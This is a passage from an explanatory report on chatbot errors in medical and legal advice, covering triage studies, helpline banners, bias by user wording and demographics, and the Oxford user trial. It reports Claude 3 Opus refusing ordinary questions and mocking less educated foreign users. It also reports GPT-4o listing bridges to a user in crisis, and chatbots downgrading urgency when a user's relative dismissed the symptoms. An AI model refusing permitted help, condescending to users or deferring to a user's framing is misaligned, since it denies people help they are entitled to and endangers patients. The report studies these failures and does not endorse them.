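The 64 messages described either a severe asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. When the researchers added 128 messages about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the body's main artery, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department every time. Pooling the two sets would lower the error rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but did badly on the asthma attack,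 where the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop.

Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. The researchers asked the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, which real users don't do, and forbade it to ask questions.

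Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested this objection on six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not on ChatGPT Health itself. With the original wording and format, the models under-triaged 17% of the time on the same four emergency descriptions. When the researchers rewrote the messages in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the new wording but required a single-letter answer, it fell to 21%.

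The free answers scored badly partly because of the grading scale. For the asthma attack, the models typically advised the patient to seek care within hours at an urgent care clinic or emergency department. The scale had no level for "today", so the graders put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. Across all the descriptions, about 60% of the free answers also depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, such as a blood sugar reading. In a real conversation, the patient could reply, and the advice might change.

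So the 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health gives dangerous advice in ordinary use. But in every format, when the asthma patient described symptoms without measurements, most of the models' answers recommended less urgent care than "emergency department now".

Doctors also disagree about the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treatment in the cases ChatGPT Health missed, but the physician who audited a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues judged the less urgent advice appropriate in that sample. If the asthma answers are defensible, ChatGPT Health's clear errors would fall to 5 of 32 messages about ketoacidosis, or 16%, which is still a high rate for a condition that can kill.

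All five of those errors occurred when the message included laboratory results. In one explanation, the chatbot described the patient's potassium and creatinine as "reassuring". Including test results and vital signs raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 55% to 78% but did not reduce under-triage in emergencies (56% with them and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance). OpenAI has since announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* Sharing records may improve its answers to routine questions without making it safer in an emergency.

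### Helplines for people in crisis

ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions. The banner appeared for only four of the descriptions, and in none of the 160 answers to the other ten.

One of the patients was a 27-year-old who had a specific method of suicide in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. The banner also appeared more reliably for a person who had not thought of a method than for people who had, although having a method usually signals greater danger. In both versions, the chatbot advised the 27-year-old to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours,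 one of two levels of urgency the physicians had accepted as reasonable. But when the message included the test results, the chatbot left out the telephone line that could have helped in the meantime.

An invented or outdated helpline number would be a hallucination in the strict sense, and could leave a caller with a dead line. The banner test recorded only whether the banner appeared, so it doesn't measure how often the number is wrong.

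In other failures, the chatbot misses the crisis altogether. Draelos and colleagues describe a study in which a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York. GPT-4o expressed sympathy and listed some of the bridges. In their own test, Llama gave a parent reasonable advice on how to ask a child about suicide, but did not add that a child who says yes needs emergency care.

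A user cannot rely on the chatbot's own confidence to spot such mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each chatbot all the facts it needed, defined the levels of urgency and asked for a confidence rating. The chatbots judged 23 emergencies to be less urgent than they were, and rated their confidence as high every time. Of all their confidence ratings, 95.6% were high, so a high rating gave almost no information about whether an answer was right.

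### Injuries and what caused them

None of these tests injured anyone. Evidence of actual injury comes mostly from single cases. In each case, what the chatbot told the person is a separate question from whether the person would have been harmed without it.

The best-documented case is a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself by replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he bought the sodium bromide online after reading in ChatGPT that bromide can take the place of chloride. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He then became paranoid about the water the staff offered him, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and doctors detained him on a psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700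 milligrams per litre, while the normal range ends at 7.3. Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was common a century ago, when many medicines contained bromide. He recovered during three weeks in hospital.

The blood test leaves little doubt that bromide made him ill. ChatGPT's role is less certain because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The man had already decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment, and the doctors think the answer he read probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. If so, the statement about bromide may have been true. The problem would then be a missing warning and a user who misapplied a fact from chemistry, rather than the hallucination people often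 cite.

OpenAI responded that, under its terms, its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the company also said it was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice. In October 2026, Illingworth put the question to four current chatbots, as described in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. None repeated the mistake, but Illingworth found omissions in their answers to this and other common health questions. The test was too small and informal to show that the danger has gone, but its results fit those of the graded studies, in which omissions outnumber false statements.

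A lawsuit from July 2026 concerns a faster illness, an embolism (a blockage in a blood vessel). A Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him, and accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* reports his allegation that ChatGPT told him "God did not design your body to endlessly fail" instead of urging him to get help. A lawsuit can make the conversation available, whereas the doctors in the bromide case never saw theirs. But even a complete record wouldn't show whether he would have gone to hospital sooner without ChatGPT's advice, or how much injury that would have prevented.

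Cause is even harder to establish in mental illness. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who developed psychosis for the first time in connection with chatbot use. They caution that in such reports it is often unclear whether the chatbot caused the illness or worsened an existing one. Someone becoming delusional may also spend more time with a chatbot, so heavy use may be partly a symptom.

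Press reports and social media supply other cases, which nobody has investigated to the same standard. Draelos and colleagues mention an elderly man who received care late because ChatGPT falsely reassured him during a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that often precedes a stroke. They also mention a man whom ChatGPT reportedly saved by sending him to an emergency department with rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. Stories of both kinds reach the public because they are striking, so we can't judge the balance of harm and benefit by counting them.

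Patient-safety organisations have issued warnings based on such cases and their own tests. ECRI, an American non-profit, ranked the misuse of chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026, ahead of sudden losses of hospital computer systems. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses and invented body parts. When ECRI's staff asked whether they could place the return electrode for electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, one chatbot wrongly said yes, which would have put a patient at risk of burns. This was a test question, and ECRI based its ranking on expert judgement about danger, not on a count of injured patients. ECRI also left out products built for health, such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards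 for 2026*.

### Why a later correction may not help

The man with bromism poisoned himself over three months. A friend, a pharmacist or a better chatbot could have stopped him in the first few weeks, and he would probably have been fine. Someone with an urgent illness doesn't have weeks in which to catch a wrong answer.

During an asthma attack, the airways narrow and the patient breathes faster, which at first lowers the level of carbon dioxide in the blood. As the breathing muscles tire, the level climbs back to normal and then above it. A slightly raised reading can therefore mean that the patient is close to respiratory failure, even though he can still talk. In one answer, ChatGPT Health called the raised level "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but also noted that the patient was still speaking in full sentences, and advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. If he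 waits at home until he can no longer speak, he may need a breathing machine or may die before reaching the hospital.

Other emergencies are similarly urgent. In most strokes a clot cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain, where cells begin to die within minutes. Doctors can often dissolve the clot, but usually only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms. A button battery stuck in a child's gullet can cause severe burns in two hours. In ketoacidosis, acid and dehydration can worsen over a few hours until the patient loses consciousness, and treatment requires insulin and fluids under close monitoring.

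Suppose a woman's face droops at nine in the evening, and a chatbot suggests that she rest and see her doctor the next day. At two in the morning her son reads the conversation and calls an ambulance. He has caught the error, but five hours have passed, which is beyond the usual time limit for treating a stroke with a clot-dissolving drug. Any estimate of how often errors lead to harm should therefore count errors that are noticed too late along with those that are never noticed. People who live alone have fewer people around them who might notice.

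Over-triage also causes problems, including hospital bills, anxiety and crowded emergency departments. But triage systems allow more over-triage than under-triage because a needless visit is usually over in a day.

### Why nobody can give an injury rate

Draelos and colleagues estimate that if 43 million American patients ask chatbots a medical question each month and 5% of the answers are unsafe, chatbots give more than two million unsafe answers a month. The figure is rough because many people ask more than once and the 5% comes from questions that all sought advice. Questions that don't seek advice, such as "Can adults get hand-foot-and-mouth from a child?", are less likely to lead to a dangerous answer.

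The estimate also covers only the answers, not whether people acted on them or were injured, and graders who only read the answers cannot determine either. (An Oxford randomised trial, discussed later, had real people use the chatbots.) If one in 100 of the two million answers injured someone, there would be 20,000 injuries a month. If one in 100,000 did, there would be 20. The graded studies are compatible with both figures.

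Injuries are also hard to count directly. The man with bromism at first told the hospital that he took no medicines or supplements, and mentioned ChatGPT only after treatment had cleared his mind. If he had died on the first day, the doctors might have found the bromide but would have had little reason to look for a chatbot. Draelos and colleagues argue that after a catastrophic outcome, nobody is likely to search the patient's chat history. The public AI Incident Database lists the bromide case, but it depends on people submitting reports. General chatbots are not regulated as medical devices, as ECRI notes, so their makers don't have a device manufacturer's duty to report injuries.

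Even a complete list of injuries would give only the gross harm. To find the net harm, researchers would need to know what similar patients did without a chatbot, including those who searched the web, asked a relative or waited. Emergency departments could start by asking every patient with a stroke, an asthma attack or ketoacidosis whether they had consulted a chatbot, what it advised and when. They could then compare how long patients with and without chatbot advice had waited before coming in.

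## Whether wording, language or schooling raises the error rate

Most tests measure one error rate for all of a chatbot's users, even though people describe the same problem in different ways. If a model makes more mistakes when the user has little schooling, writes poor English or tells a confused story, many of the users who are least able to spot a mistake are more likely to receive one.

### Questions that experts have already tidied

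Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks can't detect such a gap. LegalBench, LEXam and similar tests present the facts in a sensible order, leave out irrelevant detail and make the stage of the case clear. Someone with legal training has already done that work, which Lou and Shin call "lawyering", as distinct from the legal reasoning the tests measure. A self-represented litigant usually can't do it before questioning a chatbot, as a lawyer would, so a benchmark score is an upper bound on the accuracy she can expect. Better reasoning might even widen the gap, since it helps most when the question is already clear.

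There is good evidence that lay people write differently from lawyers. In a 2011 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, which Lou and Shin cite, chief judges and court clerks complained of lay submissions that were hard to read, left out material facts or buried them in a long chronological story. Toy-Cronin and colleagues (2022) had lay people and lawyers draft claims from the same facts in a mock online court. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the lay ones lower overall, though some lay claims rated well and some lawyers' claims rated poorly.

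Some litigants also start from a false belief about the law. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot to help write a letter refusing to leave because her landlord never signed the eviction notice, when her state doesn't require a signature. If the chatbot drafts the letter without correcting her, the letter will rely on a rule that doesn't exist. Lou and Shin consider this outcome the most worrying and probably the most likely.

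To illustrate the gap, researchers degraded 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exam questions. They tested three small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano.

The first degradation was typos. Lou and Shin put one in every four, three or two words by deleting a character, swapping two characters or substituting a neighbouring key, so "value" might become "vapue". The second was irrelevant text. They placed 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. In another version, they inserted two such sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer options. They also removed the line breaks, so the layout did not show where the question was.

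Accuracy generally fell under both treatments, and the ranking of the three models changed. More typos did not always mean lower accuracy. Lou and Shin plot the drops but don't give their sizes in the text, and they decline to draw firm conclusions. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so chance could produce a small drop.

The experiment put a typo in every second word, which is much worse than most people's writing. But the scenery it added is easier to ignore than a tenant's account of her landlord's rudeness, which sounds relevant. More importantly, the experiment did not test missing facts or false legal beliefs, which are the most serious parts of the argument.

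### Three causes of a worse answer

A user may get a worse answer because she left out a fact that the right answer depends on, because she gave every fact but in wording that the model handles badly, or because the model inferred something about her, such as her schooling or ethnicity, and changed the answer. Only the second and third cases are unequal treatment, because the model gives a worse answer to the same facts. In the first case, a lawyer may also give the wrong advice if she isn't told, for example, that an eviction notice came by text message, although she would probably ask how it came.

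The remedy depends on the cause of the error, though the harm is much the same. A tenant could lose her home because she forgot to mention a date, or because the chatbot answers the same facts differently depending on who presents them. A chatbot that asks more questions can recover the missing date, but that won't help with the second problem.

Yang and colleagues (2025), whom Lou and Shin cite, found that leaving requirements out of a prompt lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Models seldom decline to answer when a prompt is incomplete, and may instead make an assumption that the user never sees.

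### Typos, anxiety and the patient's own voice

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed the wording of patients' messages while keeping the medical facts the same. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 posts from a health forum on Reddit. They altered each message in nine ways, such as swapping the patient's gender or making the patient sound anxious or dramatic. Some of these changes added typos or extra spaces to represent people with limited English or little technical skill. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the messages.

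The models sometimes gave different answers to the same message, so the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they reran the original message. The table shows the remaining changes in one decision, whether the patient could manage the problem at home.

| Change to the message | Advice on self-care changed (percentage points) | Advice wrongly shifted to self-care (percentage points) |
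|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Anxious, uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, presumably because other advice improved. But the errors in the last column are under-triage, meaning advice to stay at home when a clinician thought the person needed care.

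In a separate test of diagnosis, on 1,333 cases taken mostly from medical exams, the changes lowered accuracy by about 7 points. The drop was almost the same when the models received a complete written case (7.5 points) as in a conversation of several turns (7.6), although Gourabathina and colleagues describe the problem as worse in conversation. The drop was also similar for typos, capital letters and a swapped gender. This suggests that any change easily disturbs the models, rather than that they have particular difficulty with the writing of people who have poor English.

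Human advice may vary with wording too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared clinicians with models on cases altered in gender, style and format. Changes in gender and style affected the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians'.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate the effect of wording from that of missing facts. The researchers had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient under financial strain, and that of a patient who talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. They used an automated check to look for every original fact in each retelling, and three physicians found none missing in a sample of 100 cases. Twelve open models then answered the exam questions. Their average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinician's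 voice, 54.6% with the patient under financial strain, and 53.1% with the third voice. On average, the models made 26% more errors with the patient voices than with the clinician's, which would mean 26% more expected harm if every other step between answer and harm were the same.

In one case, a patient with dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." The clinical version reads "no hallucinations". Given the clinical version, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease. Given the patient's wording, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, as if he had reported the symptom rather than denied it.

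Missing facts explain only a little of this gap. The patients' versions often gave the age indirectly, but where both versions stated it as a number, the gap was still 8.5 points, compared with 9.6 overall. In 84 retellings, the language model also pasted the whole original case after the financially strained patient's story. These retellings left out no facts, yet accuracy was 6.8 points lower than with the clinician's voice.

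Style may not explain all of the rest, because the patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and Singh and colleagues generated them with a setting that makes text more varied. Of the several remedies they tried, telling the model to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Having the model first rewrite the account as a clinical case, then answer from the rewrite, halved the gap but introduced new hallucinations. In 34% of the rewritten patients' accounts, the model gave an age that the patient had never stated as a number, typically wrong by eight years.

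Poor English has a smaller measured effect in everyday writing tasks. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. They rated the English from 1 to 4 on separate scales, such as vocabulary, spelling and development of ideas. One more point on a scale raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, while a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. Missing information may explain part of the effect, because a request with poorly developed ideas may also give less detail about what the user wants. The tasks included editing and fiction, so the result is only indirect evidence about legal or medical errors.

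### Answers that depend on who is asking

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested whether a model gives worse answers when the prompt describes the user. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. Of these questions, 1,000 came from science exams and 817 were about common misconceptions. In one comparison, the biographies differed in education and country but had similar wording and the same hobbies, so style had little effect. The table gives the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

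| User's biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude shows the largest gap in the table. It failed on 4.4% of the questions when given no biography and on 30.7% for the less educated Iranian, about seven times as many. Neither education nor nationality alone had nearly as large an effect. GPT-4 showed no significant difference here, although with another set of biographies its score on the science questions fell to about 94% for less educated users. Llama did badly with any biography, and almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so low education can't explain its poor results.

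Some of Claude's failures were refusals, which count as wrong in these scores. Across the main experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to tell one such user when in the cycle ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead, though it answered correctly for all the other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 44% of the responses they checked for less educated users.

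Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that caricatured user biographies, such as that of "Jimmy", a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'", may exaggerate the effect. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can build a similar profile from them.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and added the same final question to each. The questions were about symptoms, legal rights, eligibility for American benefits, politics and salaries. Most required a yes or no, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking. The researchers then compared how Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered different groups of users.

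On nearly half of the medical questions, Llama's answers differed significantly between Black and White users. Llama and Qwen were both generally more likely to advise users to seek care if they were not White, unless they were of mixed ethnicity, and less likely if they were older. Both were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits, even though the rules don't depend on gender. On legal questions, the two models tended to favour different groups. For example, Llama's answers favoured women over men, while Qwen's favoured Black users over White users.

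Averaged over a whole subject, the shifts for gender and ethnicity would move a 50% chance of a "yes" by at most two or three percentage points. With thousands of conversations behind every question, even a tiny shift is statistically significant, and Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain. Some users may also have stated their age or ethnicity outright, so the way people talk may not be the cause. The study doesn't report which group got more correct answers, but the right answer was the same for everyone, so a real difference in answers to a question means that one group was misinformed more often.

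A model can also give some groups answers that are harder to understand. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, generated 42,000 pieces of medical advice with Llama 3 8B for patients of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. The advice for intersex patients scored about two school grades harder to read than the advice for men and women, and Indigenous patients received less readable advice than White patients. Kondrup and Imouza did not measure accuracy, but errors are harder to notice in text that is hard to read.

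### Languages with less training text

A question that gives the same facts may get a worse answer in one language than in another. Models learn from far more text in some languages than in others, and researchers call those with little text low-resource languages.

The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes safety tests of an open Swiss model in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, which served as the low-resource language. Testers asked health questions that assumed a harmful claim was true. In every language except Serbian, the model consistently warned that the advice was harmful, and it almost always rejected the suggestion that a real person had been involved in a lawsuit that never existed. The tests were manual, and the report gives no error rates. Xu and colleagues released the model because it did better than other common open models, which suggests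 that other models share this weakness.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests models on knowledge that teachers need for early reading lessons. Qwen3.7 Flash, the best model costing no more than $0.10 per million tokens (units of text), scored 96.4% in English and 69.6% in Kiswahili, so it made about eight times as many errors in Kiswahili. The strongest models mostly scored above 90%, so the gap is largest for people who depend on a cheap model or one that runs offline. The gap may differ for legal and medical questions, particularly because the training text may also lack the local law.

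### Newer models and real users

*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (November 2026) found no gap. The study presented 400 real cases in six registers, or styles of speech, and two languages to eight models, including some of the most advanced. For every register, the difference in accuracy was within the models' own random variation. The researchers also compared Gemini 4 Carbon's answers case by case and found no substantive difference in any of the 400.

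This is strong evidence that leading models can now diagnose from a complete description, whatever its style. It conflicts with the 9.6-point gap that Singh and colleagues reported four months earlier, but their models were small and mostly dated from 2024 and 2025. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the larger of their twelve models did not have a smaller gap. Their retellings also contained metaphors and family stories, which may be harder to interpret than a change of register.

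No comparable result exists for the other groups of users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested models that are now more than two years old, and the sevenfold difference for Claude 3 Opus is weak evidence about Claude today. Lou and Shin used small models that were already dated in 2026. So it is unknown whether the best current models give worse legal answers to people who write like self-represented litigants. For small models and low-resource languages, the evidence of a gap is recent and fairly consistent.

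Tests with simulated users could overstate or understate the error rate. A caricature such as Jimmy may provoke a worse answer than a real Texan mechanic would get. But researchers who want a fair comparison also put the same facts in every version of a message. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* distinguishes such complete cases from conversations, in which the model has to get the facts from the patient. Real users in the Oxford trial often sent incomplete messages. A man with chest pain who doesn't know that an ache in his left arm matters may never mention it, and a test that always includes the ache will overestimate the chatbot's accuracy for him.

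## Whether users catch errors or act on them

The best evidence on whether users catch a chatbot's errors or act on them comes from a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, in which members of the public used chatbots to decide what to do about an illness. More than half of their decisions were wrong. In many cases, though, the chatbot had mentioned a correct condition that the user left out of their answer, or the user had not given the chatbot enough information.

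### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

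Each participant played the patient in up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best *disposition*, or next step, for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient should consider. The scenarios included irrelevant details, such as the patient's university course, so participants had to work out what to tell the chatbot. They then chose a disposition and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct.

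The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no human in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
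| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used them did so about a third of the time. The control group did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If exactly a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

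The chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group in choosing the right level of care. Participants chose correctly in 43% of all responses, while random guessing would have given 20%. All four groups, including the control group, tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had.

The disposition probably matters more for harm, because a patient who goes to the emergency department without knowing what is wrong will still get treatment. The models were also much weaker at choosing a disposition on their own. They got it wrong in almost 44% of cases even when given every fact, so better communication with users would not have been enough.

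### Where the information was lost

On average across the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full scenario. About half of the conversations that mentioned one ended without the participant naming it, even assuming that everyone who named a relevant condition had learned it from the chatbot.

The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, and gave participants little help in choosing among them. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

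Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with gallstones described severe stomach pain but did not say where it was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

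Two participants given the brain haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages and got opposite advice. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain or discomfort from light. GPT-4o told one of them that it might be a migraine or tension headache, and suggested painkillers and rest in a dark room. It told the other to go to an emergency room, because the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

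Only the second participant wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. GPT-4o was right to respond to that detail. Its mistake was to reassure the first participant without asking, as a doctor would have, how the headache had started. A real patient who followed that advice could have died at home, although the reply contained no obviously false statement.

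Some of the chatbots' errors were closer to hallucinations. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number, although all the participants lived in the UK. In two others, the chatbot first answered correctly, then added wrong answers when the user gave more detail. Another chatbot gave too much weight to a mention of Saudi Arabia that had little to do with the illness.

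Participants handled such answers differently. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the chatbot's possible replies. One justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which is a poor reason because chatbots often give confident but wrong answers in psychiatric emergencies. Others were more careful. One seems to have withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Another, whose scenario was kidney stone pain, noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms and then steered it to the right answer.

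Bean and colleagues did not count false statements, so their trial can't show what share of hallucinations users miss. It does show that a calculation of harm based only on false answers would be incomplete, because many participants made a wrong decision after receiving a correct suggestion or a reasonable answer to an incomplete question.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions or on conversations with a simulated patient, a second model that plays the user. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method could have predicted their results.

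The study tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. But their scores had little relation to how well people did when using the same model for the same condition. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

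GPT-4o simulated the patients by reading each scenario and asking one of the three chatbots for help. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, both well above the figures for real people. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right disposition or none did. In scenarios that were easy for the simulated patients, real people were only slightly more likely to choose the right disposition and no more likely to name a relevant condition.

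Exams also skip the step in which a doctor questions the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient, before any physical examination or laboratory test, matched the final one. A chatbot that doesn't ask questions leaves much of the diagnostic work to the patient.

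A chatbot's advice can also change when a patient mentions someone else's opinion of the symptoms. In borderline cases in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, mentioning that a friend or relative had played down the symptoms raised the odds of a changed recommendation almost twelvefold. The changes were mostly towards less urgent care, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). If a worried patient tells the chatbot that her husband thinks it's nothing, its medical advice may repeat his opinion.

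### Acted illness and newer chatbots

The participants were not ill and received £2.25 each. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for AI evaluation at Stanford, told the New York Times that people may consult a chatbot differently about their own health. Real patients could do better than the participants because they can feel where the pain is and have more reason to be careful, or worse because they may be frightened or not notice a symptom that the scenario described.

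*What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analyses real health conversations between users and chatbots, and finds that users often leave out context and ask leading questions that invite the chatbot to agree. So the incomplete messages in the trial are unlikely to have occurred just because participants were acting.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o they used. The company says that its newer models make far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations and are about six times as likely to respond with a follow-up question. If so, users may now supply some of the facts that participants left out.

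No one appears to have repeated the trial with newer models. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers who ran the trial reply that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. But one of these studies, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, used messages that researchers had written, so it can't show whether real users now explain themselves or understand the replies better. *CARE-Bench* (2026) includes one answer from ChatGPT-5.5, collected in May 2026, that contained relevant medical information but sent mixed signals about what to do. One answer can't show how common the problem is.

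Some evidence suggests that a newer chatbot can make information easier to understand. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 lay people read summaries of medical research. For three studies, participants read a summary written by experts for the public. For three others, they first asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot questions, then read a summary it had adapted to them. They understood the adapted summaries better, but the expert summaries always came first, so practice may have helped. The model also worked from a reliable text, which a patient asking about a headache doesn't have. Chan and colleagues also found that some ways of personalising the summaries increased the risk of hallucination and of reinforcing what the reader already believed.

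A repeat of the Oxford trial today would also need a different control group. In 2024, few people saw AI-written summaries at the top of their search results, but someone who only uses a search engine now may read one without opening a chatbot.

In their article on the trial, Bean and colleagues say little about which participants did worst. They asked about education, English fluency, medical expertise and experience with chatbots, but put tests of whether these affected the results in supplementary tables. The article gives no accuracy figures by education, and the background questions it lists don't cover health literacy, the ability to find and understand health information. The trial shows that ordinary adults have trouble using chatbots for medical decisions, but not how much more trouble people with little schooling have.

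It would be useful to know whether people with low health literacy catch chatbots' errors, because they may use chatbots more. In a survey of 574 older Americans, *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?*, those with inadequate health literacy had 2.36 times the odds of having used ChatGPT for medical information, after adjustment for other characteristics. But people with graduate degrees also had higher odds than those with a high school education or less.

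### Trust in a plausible answer

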